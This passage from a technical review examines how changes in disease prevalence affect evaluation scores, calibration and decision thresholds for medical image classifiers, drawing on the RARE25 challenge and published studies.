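Only the last row comes near the low prevalence of routine surveillance, although the organisers describe both private sets as reflecting it. They produced that row's prevalence with a bootstrap, which repeats a measurement on many random samples of the same data. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they kept all the healthy images and drew diseased ones at random, with replacement, until there was one for every 100 healthy images. A team's official score was the median over the repetitions.

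The challenge used three scores: AUROC, AUPRC and PPV at 90% recall. PPV at 90% recall decided the ranking. To calculate it, the organizers set each program's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the diseased images, then took the share of flagged images that were diseased. All three scores depend only on how a program orders the images, so the challenge did not test whether the programs' probabilities were calibrated.

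The winner was IMSY, a team from the German Cancer Research Center that averaged the outputs of 40 neural networks. Its PPV at 90% recall was 0.320 on the full test set and 0.035 at 100:1. Prevalence explains nearly all of that difference:

1. At 90% recall the program flags 0.90 × 3,232 ≈ 2,909 diseased images.
2. If these are 32% of all flags, the other 68% are about 6,180 healthy images.
3. The false-positive rate is therefore 6,180 / 23,176 ≈ 0.27.
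4. At 100:1 the program still flags those 6,180 healthy images, but only 0.90 × 232 ≈ 209 diseased ones.
5. The predicted PPV is 209 / (209 + 6,180) ≈ 0.033.

The gap between 0.033 and 0.035 may arise because the threshold that gives 90% recall varies slightly between samples. By design, only prevalence changes between the two settings, since the organisers drew the diseased images at random from the same test set and ran the same program on them. A user would see about two false alarms for each neoplastic image found in the first setting and 28 in the second. The AUROC on the full set, 0.920, does not reflect this difference.

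No team reached a PPV of 4% at 100:1. On the full set, the winner's PPV was 52% higher than the fifth-ranked team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth's. The tenth team's PPV was therefore about 0.14, only slightly above the 0.12 (the prevalence) expected from flagging images at random.

The development results of a team called SAINTS illustrate the problem with accuracy. On a fifth of the training images, which the team had held back, its program had an accuracy of 97.25%, a precision (PPV) of 0.78 and a recall of 0.66. These figures correspond to finding 21 of 32 diseased images among 619, with six false alarms. A program that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 94.8%. When the team lowered the threshold to reach 90% recall, the PPV fell to 0.089. At that threshold the program found 29 diseased images, eight more than before, but raised about 297 false alarms.

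### A fall that prevalence cannot explain

The team sk reported an AUROC of 0.832 in the development phase and 0.820 on the full dataset. Its AUPRC rose from 0.310 to 0.527, and its PPV at 90% recall rose from 0.015 to 0.163. A prevalence shift produces this pattern of nearly constant AUROC and large changes in AUPRC and PPV. The size of the PPV change also fits, because the likelihood ratio implied by the full-dataset PPV of 0.163 gives a PPV of about 0.014 at a negative-to-positive ratio of 100:1, close to the 0.015 reported in development.

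In five-fold cross-validation, where a team trains on four fifths of its data and tests on the remaining fifth, five times over, the AUROC of the University of Tokyo's team, UT, ranged from 0.934 to 0.960, with a mean of 0.946. On a separate development set, apparently the organisers' validation images, it was 0.771. A pure prevalence shift cannot lower an AUROC. Chance is not a plausible cause either, because the fall is 0.175 and the standard error with 103 diseased images would be about 0.03. Either the images or patients must have differed in some other way, or the cross-validation must have overestimated performance. Two differences between the images could explain the fall. The training images came from two Dutch centres and the private ones from twelve, and anonymisation had left compression artefacts in some of the training images but in none of the test images.

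UT's PPV at 90% recall on that set was 0.011. If the team had published only this number, a reader could easily have blamed the low prevalence. UT's final entry came within about 0.3% of the winner's AUROC on the test set, so either the team had improved its program by then or the development images were unusually hard.

### The same programs in a different order

Prevalence can also change which of two programs looks better. On the full RARE25 test set, the team IMSY had the highest AUPRC, 0.822. At a class ratio of 100:1, the team UT had the highest median AUPRC, 0.532. Sampling noise doesn't explain the change, because IMSY came first in at most 0.4% of the bootstrap samples at that ratio. UT came first in 58.0%, MEDAI in 40.2% and agaldran in 1.4%.

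*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec et al., 2020) showed that a change in prevalence can reverse the order of two classifiers on both F1 and AUPRC. The AUPRC order can reverse only if the ROC curves cross, because a program with a lower false-positive rate at every sensitivity also has a higher PPV at every sensitivity, whatever the prevalence. When the curves cross, prevalence determines which part of them matters. With 100 healthy images for each diseased one, fewer than half of a program's flags are correct once it flags more than 1% of healthy images, so the AUPRC depends mostly on how few healthy images get the very highest scores. At 12% prevalence, a much larger part of the ranking contributes. IMSY was probably better over that larger part and UT better at the top.

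Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting PPV, F1 or AUPRC against prevalence instead of reporting a single value, partly because a team could otherwise choose the prevalence at which its own method ranks first.

### AUROC or AUPRC for rare diseases

Researchers disagree about whether the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve better suits imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for precision and recall in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.16, both datasets had 500 true positives, but false positives rose from 160 in the first to 1,600 in the second. The ROC plots were identical, while the precision-recall plots showed precision at that point falling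 from about 75% to about 25%.

In one simulation, two classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8, but their AUPRCs differed because one had far more of the positives among its top scores. In a real example, the detection of microRNA genes among 111 positive and 13,444 negative candidates, the program with the best AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, while another with an AUROC of 0.772 had an AUPRC of 0.106.

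Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the identical ROC plots are correct because the classifier is the same, and that imbalance does not inflate the AUROC. In their simulations of 10,000 cases with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, three classifiers of different quality each kept the same median AUROC at every ratio, while their AUPRCs changed drastically. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, which compares a wider range of scores at different prevalences, also favors AUROC.

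Richardson and colleagues add that no simple correction makes AUPRCs comparable. A classifier that guesses has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, but neither subtracting that baseline nor dividing by it removes the effect of prevalence. For the classifier in the table above, subtracting gives 0.43, 0.61 and 0.31 at the three prevalences, and dividing gives 1.9, 7.1 and 32. The baseline can differ even within one dataset, as it does for pneumothorax between the two ChestX-ray14 test sets.

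McDermott and colleagues object to the AUPRC on different grounds. They ask how much each score improves when a model corrects one mistake, meaning a healthy case ranked directly above a diseased one. Suppose ten images are ranked from highest to lowest score, with the diseased ones second and last. The AUROC is 0.44 and the AUPRC, calculated as the average of the PPVs at the two diseased images, is 0.35. Moving the first diseased image up one place raises the AUROC to 0.50 and the AUPRC to 0.60. Moving the last one up instead also raises the AUROC to 0.50, but the AUPRC only to 0.36. In screening, the diseased image in last place is the cancer most likely to be missed, so the AUPRC rises least when the model corrects the most important mistake. They recommend the AUPRC where false alarms are expensive and misses matter little, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

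Their other objection concerns groups of patients with different prevalences. In a simulation with one group at 5% and another at 1%, they repeatedly made whichever change to the ranking most improved the overall score. Choosing changes by AUROC helped both groups, but choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group and, in the more realistic version, worsened performance in the 1% group. On four real datasets, all tabular rather than imaging, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias toward the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence. A team that pools images from a cancer centre and a screening clinic and selects its model by AUPRC may favour the cancer centre's patients in the same way.

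McDermott and colleagues nevertheless found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited nothing in support. Klontzas and colleagues still call AUPRC far more informative at low prevalence, arguing that many true negatives can make the AUROC misleadingly high. But adding more healthy cases of the same kind does not change the AUROC. A better argument for AUPRC is that readers tend to take a high AUROC as a sign that most flagged cases have the disease.

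Much of the dispute over the AUROC and AUPRC is about what the score is for. The AUPRC is unsuitable for comparing models across datasets with different prevalences. Neither area is much help in estimating how many false alarms a clinic would face, because each averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Saito and Rehmsmeier have a point that the AUROC can hide differences among the top scores. Richardson and colleagues respond by proposing a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a limit such as 0.1 and does not change with prevalence. That range would not suit RARE25, however, where the best program had a false-positive rate of 0.27 at the required recall. The organisers' main score, PPV at a stated recall and prevalence, directly measures the share of alarms that would be correct. The false-positive rate at the same recall lets readers recalculate the PPV for their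 own patients, and reporting it as well follows the advice of Klontzas and colleagues to report both kinds of score.

### Few cases in one class

A score whose expected value does not depend on prevalence can still become much less certain when one class is rare. At 1% prevalence, a test set of 1,000 images has ten diseased ones. If a classifier flags nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%. The specificity, measured on the other 990 images, is accurate to within two percentage points. In a balanced set of the same size, both would be accurate to within about three. When healthy cases are scarce, specificity is the less certain score, as in the breast-mass set with only two benign masses.

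The AUROC is also unreliable when either class has few cases. For a classifier that guesses, its standard deviation is 0.02 with 500 cases of each class but 0.09 with ten diseased and 990 healthy cases. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. At the most extreme ratios, the runs that scored above 0.5 did so by about 0.25 on average, so random predictions could score 0.75 by luck. They attribute this to imbalance, but the number of cases is the more likely cause. With a single positive case, the AUROC depends only on where that case ranks. Guessing makes every rank equally likely, so the runs that score above 0.5 do so by exactly 0.25 on average. A hundred positive cases among 10,000 would give the same ratio as one among 100, but a far steadier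 score.

At low prevalence, uncertainty in the false-positive rate often limits how precisely PPV can be estimated. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a rate of 0.001 measured on 10,000 negative cases. That is ten false positives, so a few more or fewer would change the rate substantially. They prove that the absolute error in PPV, at any prevalence, is at most the larger of the relative errors in sensitivity and in the false-positive rate. If sensitivity is 0.60 ± 0.06 and the false-positive rate is 0.0010 ± 0.0001, both relative errors are 10%, and the PPV is within 0.10 of its estimate. If the false-positive rate is instead 0.0010 ± 0.0005, its relative error is 50%, and the PPV is only guaranteed to be within 0.50 of its estimate.

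A team should therefore not discard cases to match a target prevalence. Brabec and colleagues tested this on 50,000 everyday photographs, of which one in 1,000 showed an agama, a kind of lizard. They wanted the precision-recall curve at a prevalence of 1%. When they removed negative images at random until only 5,000 images were left, the curve was noticeably different each time. Keeping every image and using 1% as the prevalence in the PPV formula gave one curve based on all the data.

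The RARE25 bootstrap discards cases in the same way, but from the diseased class. Each repetition uses about 232 of the 3,232 available diseased images, so at a fixed threshold the standard error of the sensitivity is 0.020 instead of 0.005. This widens the published intervals unnecessarily. However, the organisers also made the intervals too narrow in another respect by never resampling the healthy images and by drawing single images rather than patients, which understates the uncertainty wherever one patient contributed several. Estimation was harder for the teams during development because they had only 158 diseased training images. Each fold of a five-fold cross-validation has about 32 of these, so 90% recall allows only three or four misses. Agaldran's PPV at that recall varied so much between folds that the team considered it difficult to estimate reliably.

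## Why probabilities and decision thresholds do not carry over

A calibrated probability of disease depends on what the image shows and on how common the disease was in the data used to fit the model. In a pure prevalence shift, the prevalence changes, but a given image finding remains equally strong evidence for or against disease. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the resulting error in the model's probability.

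### The shift in log-odds

The odds of disease for a patient with image x are the product of two numbers:

odds of disease given x = [P(x | diseased) / P(x | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio of the image. A pure prevalence shift leaves the images within each class distributed as before, so this ratio stays the same. The second bracket is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image, and it changes with the prevalence π. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and subtracting the old version from the new one removes the likelihood ratio:

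logit p_new(x) = logit p_old(x) + [logit π_new − logit π_old]

The added term does not contain x, so the correct logit shifts by the same amount for every patient. Tasche (2025) gives the same result in terms of probabilities in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*. He credits the general formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that statisticians knew the special case for logistic regression by 1979. Banks use the formula to adjust estimates of borrowers' default risk.

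If a model is calibrated at 50% prevalence and used at 1%, the log-odds of disease fall from 0 to ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, so each logit must be lowered by 4.60. A score of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20, which becomes −2.40, a probability of 0.083. The corrected probability reaches 0.5 when the original logit is 4.60, a score of 0.99.

| Score from the model calibrated at 50% | Correct probability at 10% prevalence | Correct probability at 1% prevalence |
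|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

At 1% prevalence, the error in log-odds is 4.60 in every row, but the error in probability varies from 0.09 to 0.82. Old scores between 0.98 and 0.995 correspond to probabilities between 0.33 and 0.67. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) argues that calibration in a band around the decision threshold may be enough for good decisions. At this prevalence, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an old score of about 0.99, so the band falls where a validation set may have few images.

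With more than two classes, the logit of each class moves by the logarithm of its new share divided by its old share.

A simpler correction is to multiply all the probabilities by one number so that their average equals the new prevalence. Tasche calls this scaling and points out that many different transformations give the right average. In the 1% example from the start, the classifier outputs 0.90 for 108 flagged cases and 0.10 for the other 892, so the probabilities add up to 186 diseased patients when there are only ten. Dividing every probability by 18.6 brings the total to ten, but the outputs become 0.048 and 0.005 when the correct values are 0.083 and 0.001. The shift in log-odds gives the right total and both correct values. Scaling can also push probabilities above 1 when the prevalence rises.

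### Why development data hide the error

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the outputs equal the true P(Y | X) in the training data, which depends on the training prevalence. Any split with the same prevalence and the same kind of images has the same P(Y | X), so predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on a random internal test set, however much its prevalence differs from the clinic's. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with simulated data for which the best possible probabilities are known. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the source data but still need correcting on a target with different class shares.

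Real networks are often badly calibrated even without a shift, and training on balanced batches adds a further offset. The UK mammography team trained on balanced batches and then tested at 2.0% prevalence. If the network fitted those batches well, its logits would have been about 3.9 too high at test time. Comparing the average prediction with the prevalence would reveal this offset on the validation split, which also had 2.0% prevalence, but not on a class-balanced test set.

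Some calibration measures can also miss the error. The most common, expected calibration error (ECE), groups images by the model's confidence in its predicted class and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The classifier in the example is 90% confident about every image and correct on 90% of images at both 50% and 1% prevalence, so its ECE is zero on both test sets. Yet at 1% prevalence, only about 8% of the images it calls diseased are diseased. Its overconfidence in those predictions is offset by underconfidence in its healthy predictions. The two errors cancel exactly only because sensitivity and specificity are equal, but opposite errors can partly cancel whenever both predicted classes share a confidence group.

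A class-wise calibration error, which compares predicted and observed frequencies for each class separately, is zero on the balanced set and 0.18 on the set with 1% prevalence. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome (lower is better), is 0.09 on both sets. That is a poor score at 1% prevalence, where a program that gave every patient a probability of 0.01 would score 0.01.

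### Why temperature scaling cannot repair it

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number T, which developers choose to minimise cross-entropy on the validation set. A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, so it stays at 0.5 for any T, although the correct value at 1% prevalence is 0.01. Temperature scaling also cannot move a score across 0.5, as the score of 0.90 requires.

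Fitting a temperature to labelled data from the clinic would not help. On all 1,000 cases of the 1% set, the best value would be T = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature adjusts only how confident the model is, and its 90% confidence already matches its overall accuracy.

Affine scaling adds a constant for each class, giving logits z/T + b. With two classes, only the difference between the constants matters, and setting the diseased class's constant 4.60 below the other's fully corrects for the change in prevalence. But the data used to fit the constants must have the deployment prevalence. If a model is already calibrated on a validation split with the training prevalence, fitting on that split gives a difference near zero. Godau and colleagues therefore weight the calibration data to resemble the deployment population.

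The temperature still matters when a network is overconfident. If its logits are all twice as large as they should be, a raw score of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of 0.91 at 50% prevalence and 0.09 at 1%. Subtracting the prevalence correction of 4.60 from the raw logit without first halving it gives a probability of 0.50 at 1% prevalence, more than five times too high.

Adding a constant for each class can help even when prevalence has not shifted. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. After temperature scaling, the average predicted probability of each class still differed from its true share of new images from the same distribution. Adding the constants made the difference significantly smaller.

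They also took photographs of the retina graded for diabetic retinopathy, 73% of them healthy, and resampled the test images so that 50% or 90% were healthy. They then adjusted the model's probabilities using class shares estimated from the unlabelled test images. When they calibrated with 1,500 images and temperature alone, this adjustment raised accuracy by a median of 2.7 percentage points at 50% healthy and 2.1 at 90%. Adding the constants increased the gains to 4.6 and 3.7 points. In this experiment, the constants removed a bias that existed before the shift, and the estimated class shares corrected for the shift itself.

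### Thresholds that move and thresholds that stay

Whether a threshold still works after a pure prevalence shift depends on what the developers tuned it for.

Accuracy is highest when the classifier flags only the images whose correct probability of disease exceeds 0.5. This probability exceeds 0.5 when the image's likelihood ratio is greater than the number of healthy patients per diseased patient, which is 1 at 50% prevalence, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. If a model was calibrated at 50% prevalence, the best threshold for its output is therefore 0.50 at 50% prevalence, 0.90 at 10% and 0.99 at 1%.

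Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that the threshold on calibrated probabilities that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. If the best possible F1 is 0.64, for instance, the classifier should flag every image with a probability of at least 0.32. Prevalence changes both the achievable F1 and the probabilities. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has no equally simple rule, but its best threshold is easy to find numerically.

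The following table gives the best thresholds for a model calibrated at 50% prevalence, on the model's original scale. The classifier is the one used earlier to compare scores, with an AUROC of 0.93 and normally distributed scores of equal spread in the two classes.

| Threshold tuned for | Prevalence 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
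| MCC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Youden's index | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a team tunes its threshold for F1 on balanced data and keeps the resulting value of 0.43 at 1% prevalence, it gets an F1 of 0.09, while the same model could reach 0.36 with a retuned threshold. If the team tunes for accuracy instead, keeping the threshold of 0.50 gives an accuracy of 0.86, while retuning would give 0.99.

A threshold that maximises a performance metric may not serve patients well. At 1% prevalence, the threshold with the highest accuracy finds only 14% of diseased patients. Tuning a weak classifier for F1 can instead flag too many patients. Lipton and colleagues show that if the classifier's scores contain no information, flagging everyone maximises the expected F1 at any prevalence. A chest X-ray model with a separate F1-tuned threshold for each finding could therefore flag a rare finding, such as a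 hernia, in a large share of patients because it detects that finding badly.

Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Raising the threshold past a given score lowers sensitivity by the share of diseased images with that score and raises specificity by the share of healthy images with it. The index is highest where these two shares are equal, which means the likelihood ratio is 1. A pure prevalence shift changes neither share, so the best threshold stays the same. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it has the same best threshold. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on judging the output of language models, recommends using Youden's index to set thresholds on labelled data kept separate from the final test set.

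The threshold is stable only on the model's original scale. After a correction from 50% to 1% prevalence, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.01, so a team that corrects the probabilities must convert the threshold too. The index also gives the diseased and healthy classes equal total weight, so at 1% prevalence it counts one missed patient as heavily as 99 false alarms. In the example, only about 6% of flags would then be correct. A clinic might accept that in a screening programme, but it should make that choice deliberately.

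A threshold set to reach a given sensitivity, such as the 90% recall in RARE25, also stays the same when prevalence changes, because sensitivity depends only on the diseased images. A threshold set to reach a given PPV or to flag a fixed share of patients has to change. None of these thresholds is guaranteed to remain valid if the images within a class change, as Vangala and colleagues found with a Youden threshold for children's pneumonia.

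### Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss

Developers usually save a copy of the network, a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. If the validation split has a different prevalence, the loss partly measures how well a checkpoint's outputs happen to suit that prevalence. Consider two checkpoints from a network trained on balanced data:

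| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 each | 0.85 each |
| Output for flagged and unflagged images | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy loss at 50% prevalence | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Cross-entropy loss at 1% prevalence | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Loss at 1% if each output equalled the observed frequency | 0.039 | 0.044 |

Checkpoint A separates the classes better than checkpoint B and has the lower loss on balanced data. On a validation split with 1% prevalence, the developers would keep B, because most images there are healthy and B's outputs are lower. Recalibrating both checkpoints to the validation data removes B's advantage, and A again has the lower loss (last row).

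*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss into a calibration error, which recalibration can remove, and a refinement error, which remains. The two generally reach their minimums at different points in training, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss minimises neither. The paper recommends comparing checkpoints by their loss after temperature scaling, which gave a lower test loss in its experiments. When the prevalence differs, recalibration needs a constant as well as a temperature. With temperature alone, B's loss at 1% prevalence would fall to 0.17 and A's would stay at 0.33, so B would still be chosen.

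Another option is to choose by a score that a pure prevalence shift does not affect, such as AUROC or balanced accuracy. These scores become erratic when the validation set has few diseased cases, as in CheXpert, which has eight pneumonia images in its validation set.

The criterion for choosing a checkpoint matters even when the prevalences match. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria on 26 tabular datasets and two everyday-image datasets and found that none was best everywhere. Choosing by the final evaluation score often matched or beat choosing by a loss if training ran for its full length, but it could do worse if the same score also decided when to stop training. The study did not vary prevalence between splits, so how often a mismatch leads real teams to keep a worse checkpoint remains an open question.

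### Thirty medical tasks with a controlled shift

Godau and colleagues measured these effects on their 30 public tasks, which range from 1,200 to 121,583 images and from two to eight classes. The images include X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy frames and photographs of the retina. They split each task's images into 50% for training, 10% for validation and calibration, 10% for a class-balanced development test set, and 30% to represent clinical deployment. From that last part they drew deployment sets with imbalance ratios (the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest) from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.5.

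All the networks had the same architecture and were trained on balanced samples. The deployment sets came from the same data as the other sets, with only the class shares altered, so this is close to a pure prevalence shift. In a two-class task, a class ratio of 10 means that the rarer class makes up 9% of cases, and the correct logit moves by ln(10) = 2.3, half the logit distance between 50% and 1%. The experiments therefore cover moderate shifts, and screening for a rare disease would involve larger ones.

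The class-wise calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. Affine scaling prevented it consistently only when the researchers also weighted the calibration data by the deployment prevalences, which kept the error close to zero up to the highest imbalance ratio. The comparison supports the derivation fairly directly, since it separates the effect of including a constant from the effect of fitting it at the right prevalence.

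For the 24 two-class tasks, the researchers compared each score with the best that any threshold could achieve on the deployment set. Thresholds tuned on the balanced test set scored below that maximum once the prevalence changed. When the probabilities had been corrected for the new prevalence, choosing the more probable class (a threshold of 0.5) gave the best accuracy, but not the best F1 or MCC. Correcting the probabilities lowered the expected cost of errors by an average of 25%.

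The third experiment produced the differences between balanced and deployment scores mentioned earlier. Their largest values at a ratio of 10 depended on recalibration:

| Score | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| MCC | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Recalibration made the difference in accuracy larger, probably because a recalibrated classifier chooses the common class more often, which raises accuracy on an imbalanced set and moves it further from the balanced result. A large difference therefore shows that the development score is a poor forecast, but does not show that the classifier has become worse. An F1 that is off by 0.46 is still a serious problem for anyone who reads a published score as an estimate of clinical performance.

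Few researchers seem to take precautions. Godau and colleagues found that only one paper in 53 mentioned recalibration, and that about three quarters did not specify a rule for turning scores into decisions. They assume that most of these papers used the class with the highest probability, the rule that depends most directly on calibration.

The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), keeps the 30 tasks and the conclusions about calibration, thresholds and scores. It mainly adds evidence that developers can estimate deployment prevalences from the data, and it builds a new workflow around these estimates. The conference paper had listed estimating them from the data as one option, alongside using medical records and epidemiological studies. If the estimates are reliable, a hospital could correct a model without first finding out how common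 the disease is among its patients.

### Calibration when several things change at once

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied less tidy conditions. They trained 420 models on eight datasets, four of them medical, and tested calibration on data from other hospitals, scanners or laboratories:

| Dataset and task | Training and validation images | Shifted test images | What changes |
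|---|---|---|---|
| CXR: chest X-rays with or without a finding | 129,732 and 23,086 from CheXpert | 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR | Scanner, prevalence, population |
| RETINA: five grades of diabetic retinopathy | 35,126 and 10,715 from EyePACS | 1,744 from Messidor, 3,662 from Aptos | Scanner, prevalence, population |
| EMBED: four grades of breast density | 169,758 and 43,055 from one scanner model | Six sets of 498 to 108,369 | Scanner or image type |
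| CameLyon: tumour in tissue samples | 272,192 and 30,244 from three hospitals | 34,904 and 85,054 from two other hospitals | Staining |

Some models were trained from scratch, starting with random weights, and others were fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on very big image collections. The five foundation models used for the medical tasks included DINOv2, trained on general images, and BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text. On both familiar and shifted data, the fine-tuned models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whichever calibration method the researchers applied. A comparison of model sizes indicated that this was due to the earlier training rather than the larger number of parameters.

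Foundation models still need the logit shift, and even a perfectly calibrated one would need the same constant as any other model. Among the medical datasets, only CXR and RETINA involve a change in prevalence, and in both the scanners and patients change too, so their results cannot show how much of any calibration error came from prevalence. Better class separation reduces the error, because the same logit shift changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. If sensitivity and specificity in the earlier example were 0.99 instead of 0.90, with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, the class-wise calibration error at 1% prevalence would be 0.02 instead of 0.18. Foundation models may benefit from this, since they also classified better.

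Single models were best calibrated on shifted data when the researchers fitted the temperature on a mixture of validation images and photographs of textures. The textures were unrelated to any of the tasks, and each was labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. This made the models less confident and often worsened calibration on familiar data, including in CXR, RETINA and CameLyon. In groups of three models with averaged outputs, the texture photographs often worsened calibration on shifted data too, and calibrating each model in the ordinary way before averaging worked better.

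Lowering confidence makes sense for unfamiliar images, but it is the wrong correction for a rarer disease. With two classes, the texture photographs pull probabilities towards 0.5, whereas at 1% prevalence an image with no evidence either way should get 0.01. None of the calibration methods in the study used the new hospital's prevalence. The study mainly used ECE and the Brier score, which can both stay unchanged when only prevalence shifts, so its ranking of methods is weak evidence of which would work best under such a shift.

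## When the patients or the images change along with the prevalence

The formulas so far take a classifier's sensitivity and specificity from one dataset and apply them at another prevalence. This works only if disease is equally hard to detect in the diseased cases of both datasets and equally easy to rule out in the healthy ones. Where disease is more common, both the diseased and the healthy patients are often different.

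### The spectrum effect

Doctors refer patients to specialist hospitals because something already looks wrong, so these patients are more likely than people in a screening programme to have the disease being tested for, and it is more often advanced. Those without the disease are also more likely to have some other illness. The resulting differences in a test's accuracy are called the spectrum effect.

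Suppose a classifier for lung cancer flags 95% of advanced tumours and 60% of early ones. Among people without cancer, it flags 5% of those with clear lungs and 30% of those with another lung disease. These four rates are the same everywhere, and only the mix of patients differs:

| | Specialist hospital | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cancer | 30% | 2% |
| Advanced tumours among the cancers | 80% | 20% |
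| Other lung disease among people without cancer | 60% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.925 |

The hospital's sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88, and the screening programme's is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. The difference is due entirely to the hospital's larger share of easier positives.

If a team measures the classifier's sensitivity and specificity at the hospital and applies the PPV formula with the screening programme's prevalence of 2%, it expects 24 missed cancers and 1,960 false alarms per 10,000 people screened. The programme would actually miss more cancers (66) and have fewer false alarms (735), so its PPV would be 0.15 instead of the predicted 0.08. Bayes' rule gives the right PPV if the team uses the programme's own sensitivity and specificity.

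Many diseases have no sharp boundary, so a change in prevalence almost inevitably changes the mix of patients within each class. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models disease as the upper end of a continuous trait. If the population's average falls and the cut-off stays in place, fewer people have the disease, and more of those who do are only just above the cut-off. In the model, sensitivity then falls and specificity rises. Both vary by 30%, and the likelihood ratios change tenfold. The logit correction assumes that these ratios stay constant, but a tenfold change is as large as the entire correction for a move from 50% to 9% prevalence.

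The largest review of real tests shows the same pattern. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses and grouped the studies in each meta-analysis into quartiles by prevalence. The odds of correctly identifying a diseased patient were 1.47 times as high in the top quartile as in the bottom one, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in the bottom quartile would therefore have values of about 0.85 and 0.81 in the top one. An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses found changes of up to 40 percentage points. Specificity also tended to fall as prevalence rose in that analysis, but sensitivity followed no clear pattern.

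These are associations between studies, and severity is only one possible cause. An imperfect reference standard or differences in where studies recruit can produce a similar association. About a fifth of the studies concerned imaging, and the results were consistent across types of test. Murad and colleagues excluded case–control studies, in which researchers choose diseased and healthy people separately, so their figures do not apply to test sets enriched by label alone.

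The effect can be small for a particular product and finding. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* tested chest X-ray software at two settings. On its own, the software detected 100% of masses and 95.3% of the smaller nodules at the more sensitive setting, and 93.8% and 89.4% at the more specific one. Even a complete change from masses to nodules would therefore lower its sensitivity by less than five percentage points. Differences within the healthy class had a larger effect on the human readers, whose specificity without the software's help was 11 to 14 points lower on images that showed medical devices than on images without them.

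Rules for including cases can create such differences within a single hospital. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, give the example of excluding X-rays from portable machines, which removes many of the sickest patients. They also describe studies that exclude patients with a second illness only if those patients do not have the disease of interest. This makes the healthy class unrealistically easy to recognise, and adjusting for prevalence would not correct it.

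A larger change in patients can also lower the AUROC. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight networks, six of them foundation models, on adult chest X-rays and tested them on children's. The average AUROC over five labels fell from about 0.92 to about 0.78, and every network lost more than 0.10. Some of the loss may come from labelling, because an adult training image counted as positive if any of three radiologists reported the finding, while a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Correcting for prevalence could not restore the AUROC, because the correction adds the same constant to every logit and so leaves the order of the images unchanged.

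### When the hospital predicts the disease

When a dataset pools images from hospitals with different prevalence, a network can score well partly by recognising the hospital, provided the images contain clues to their source.

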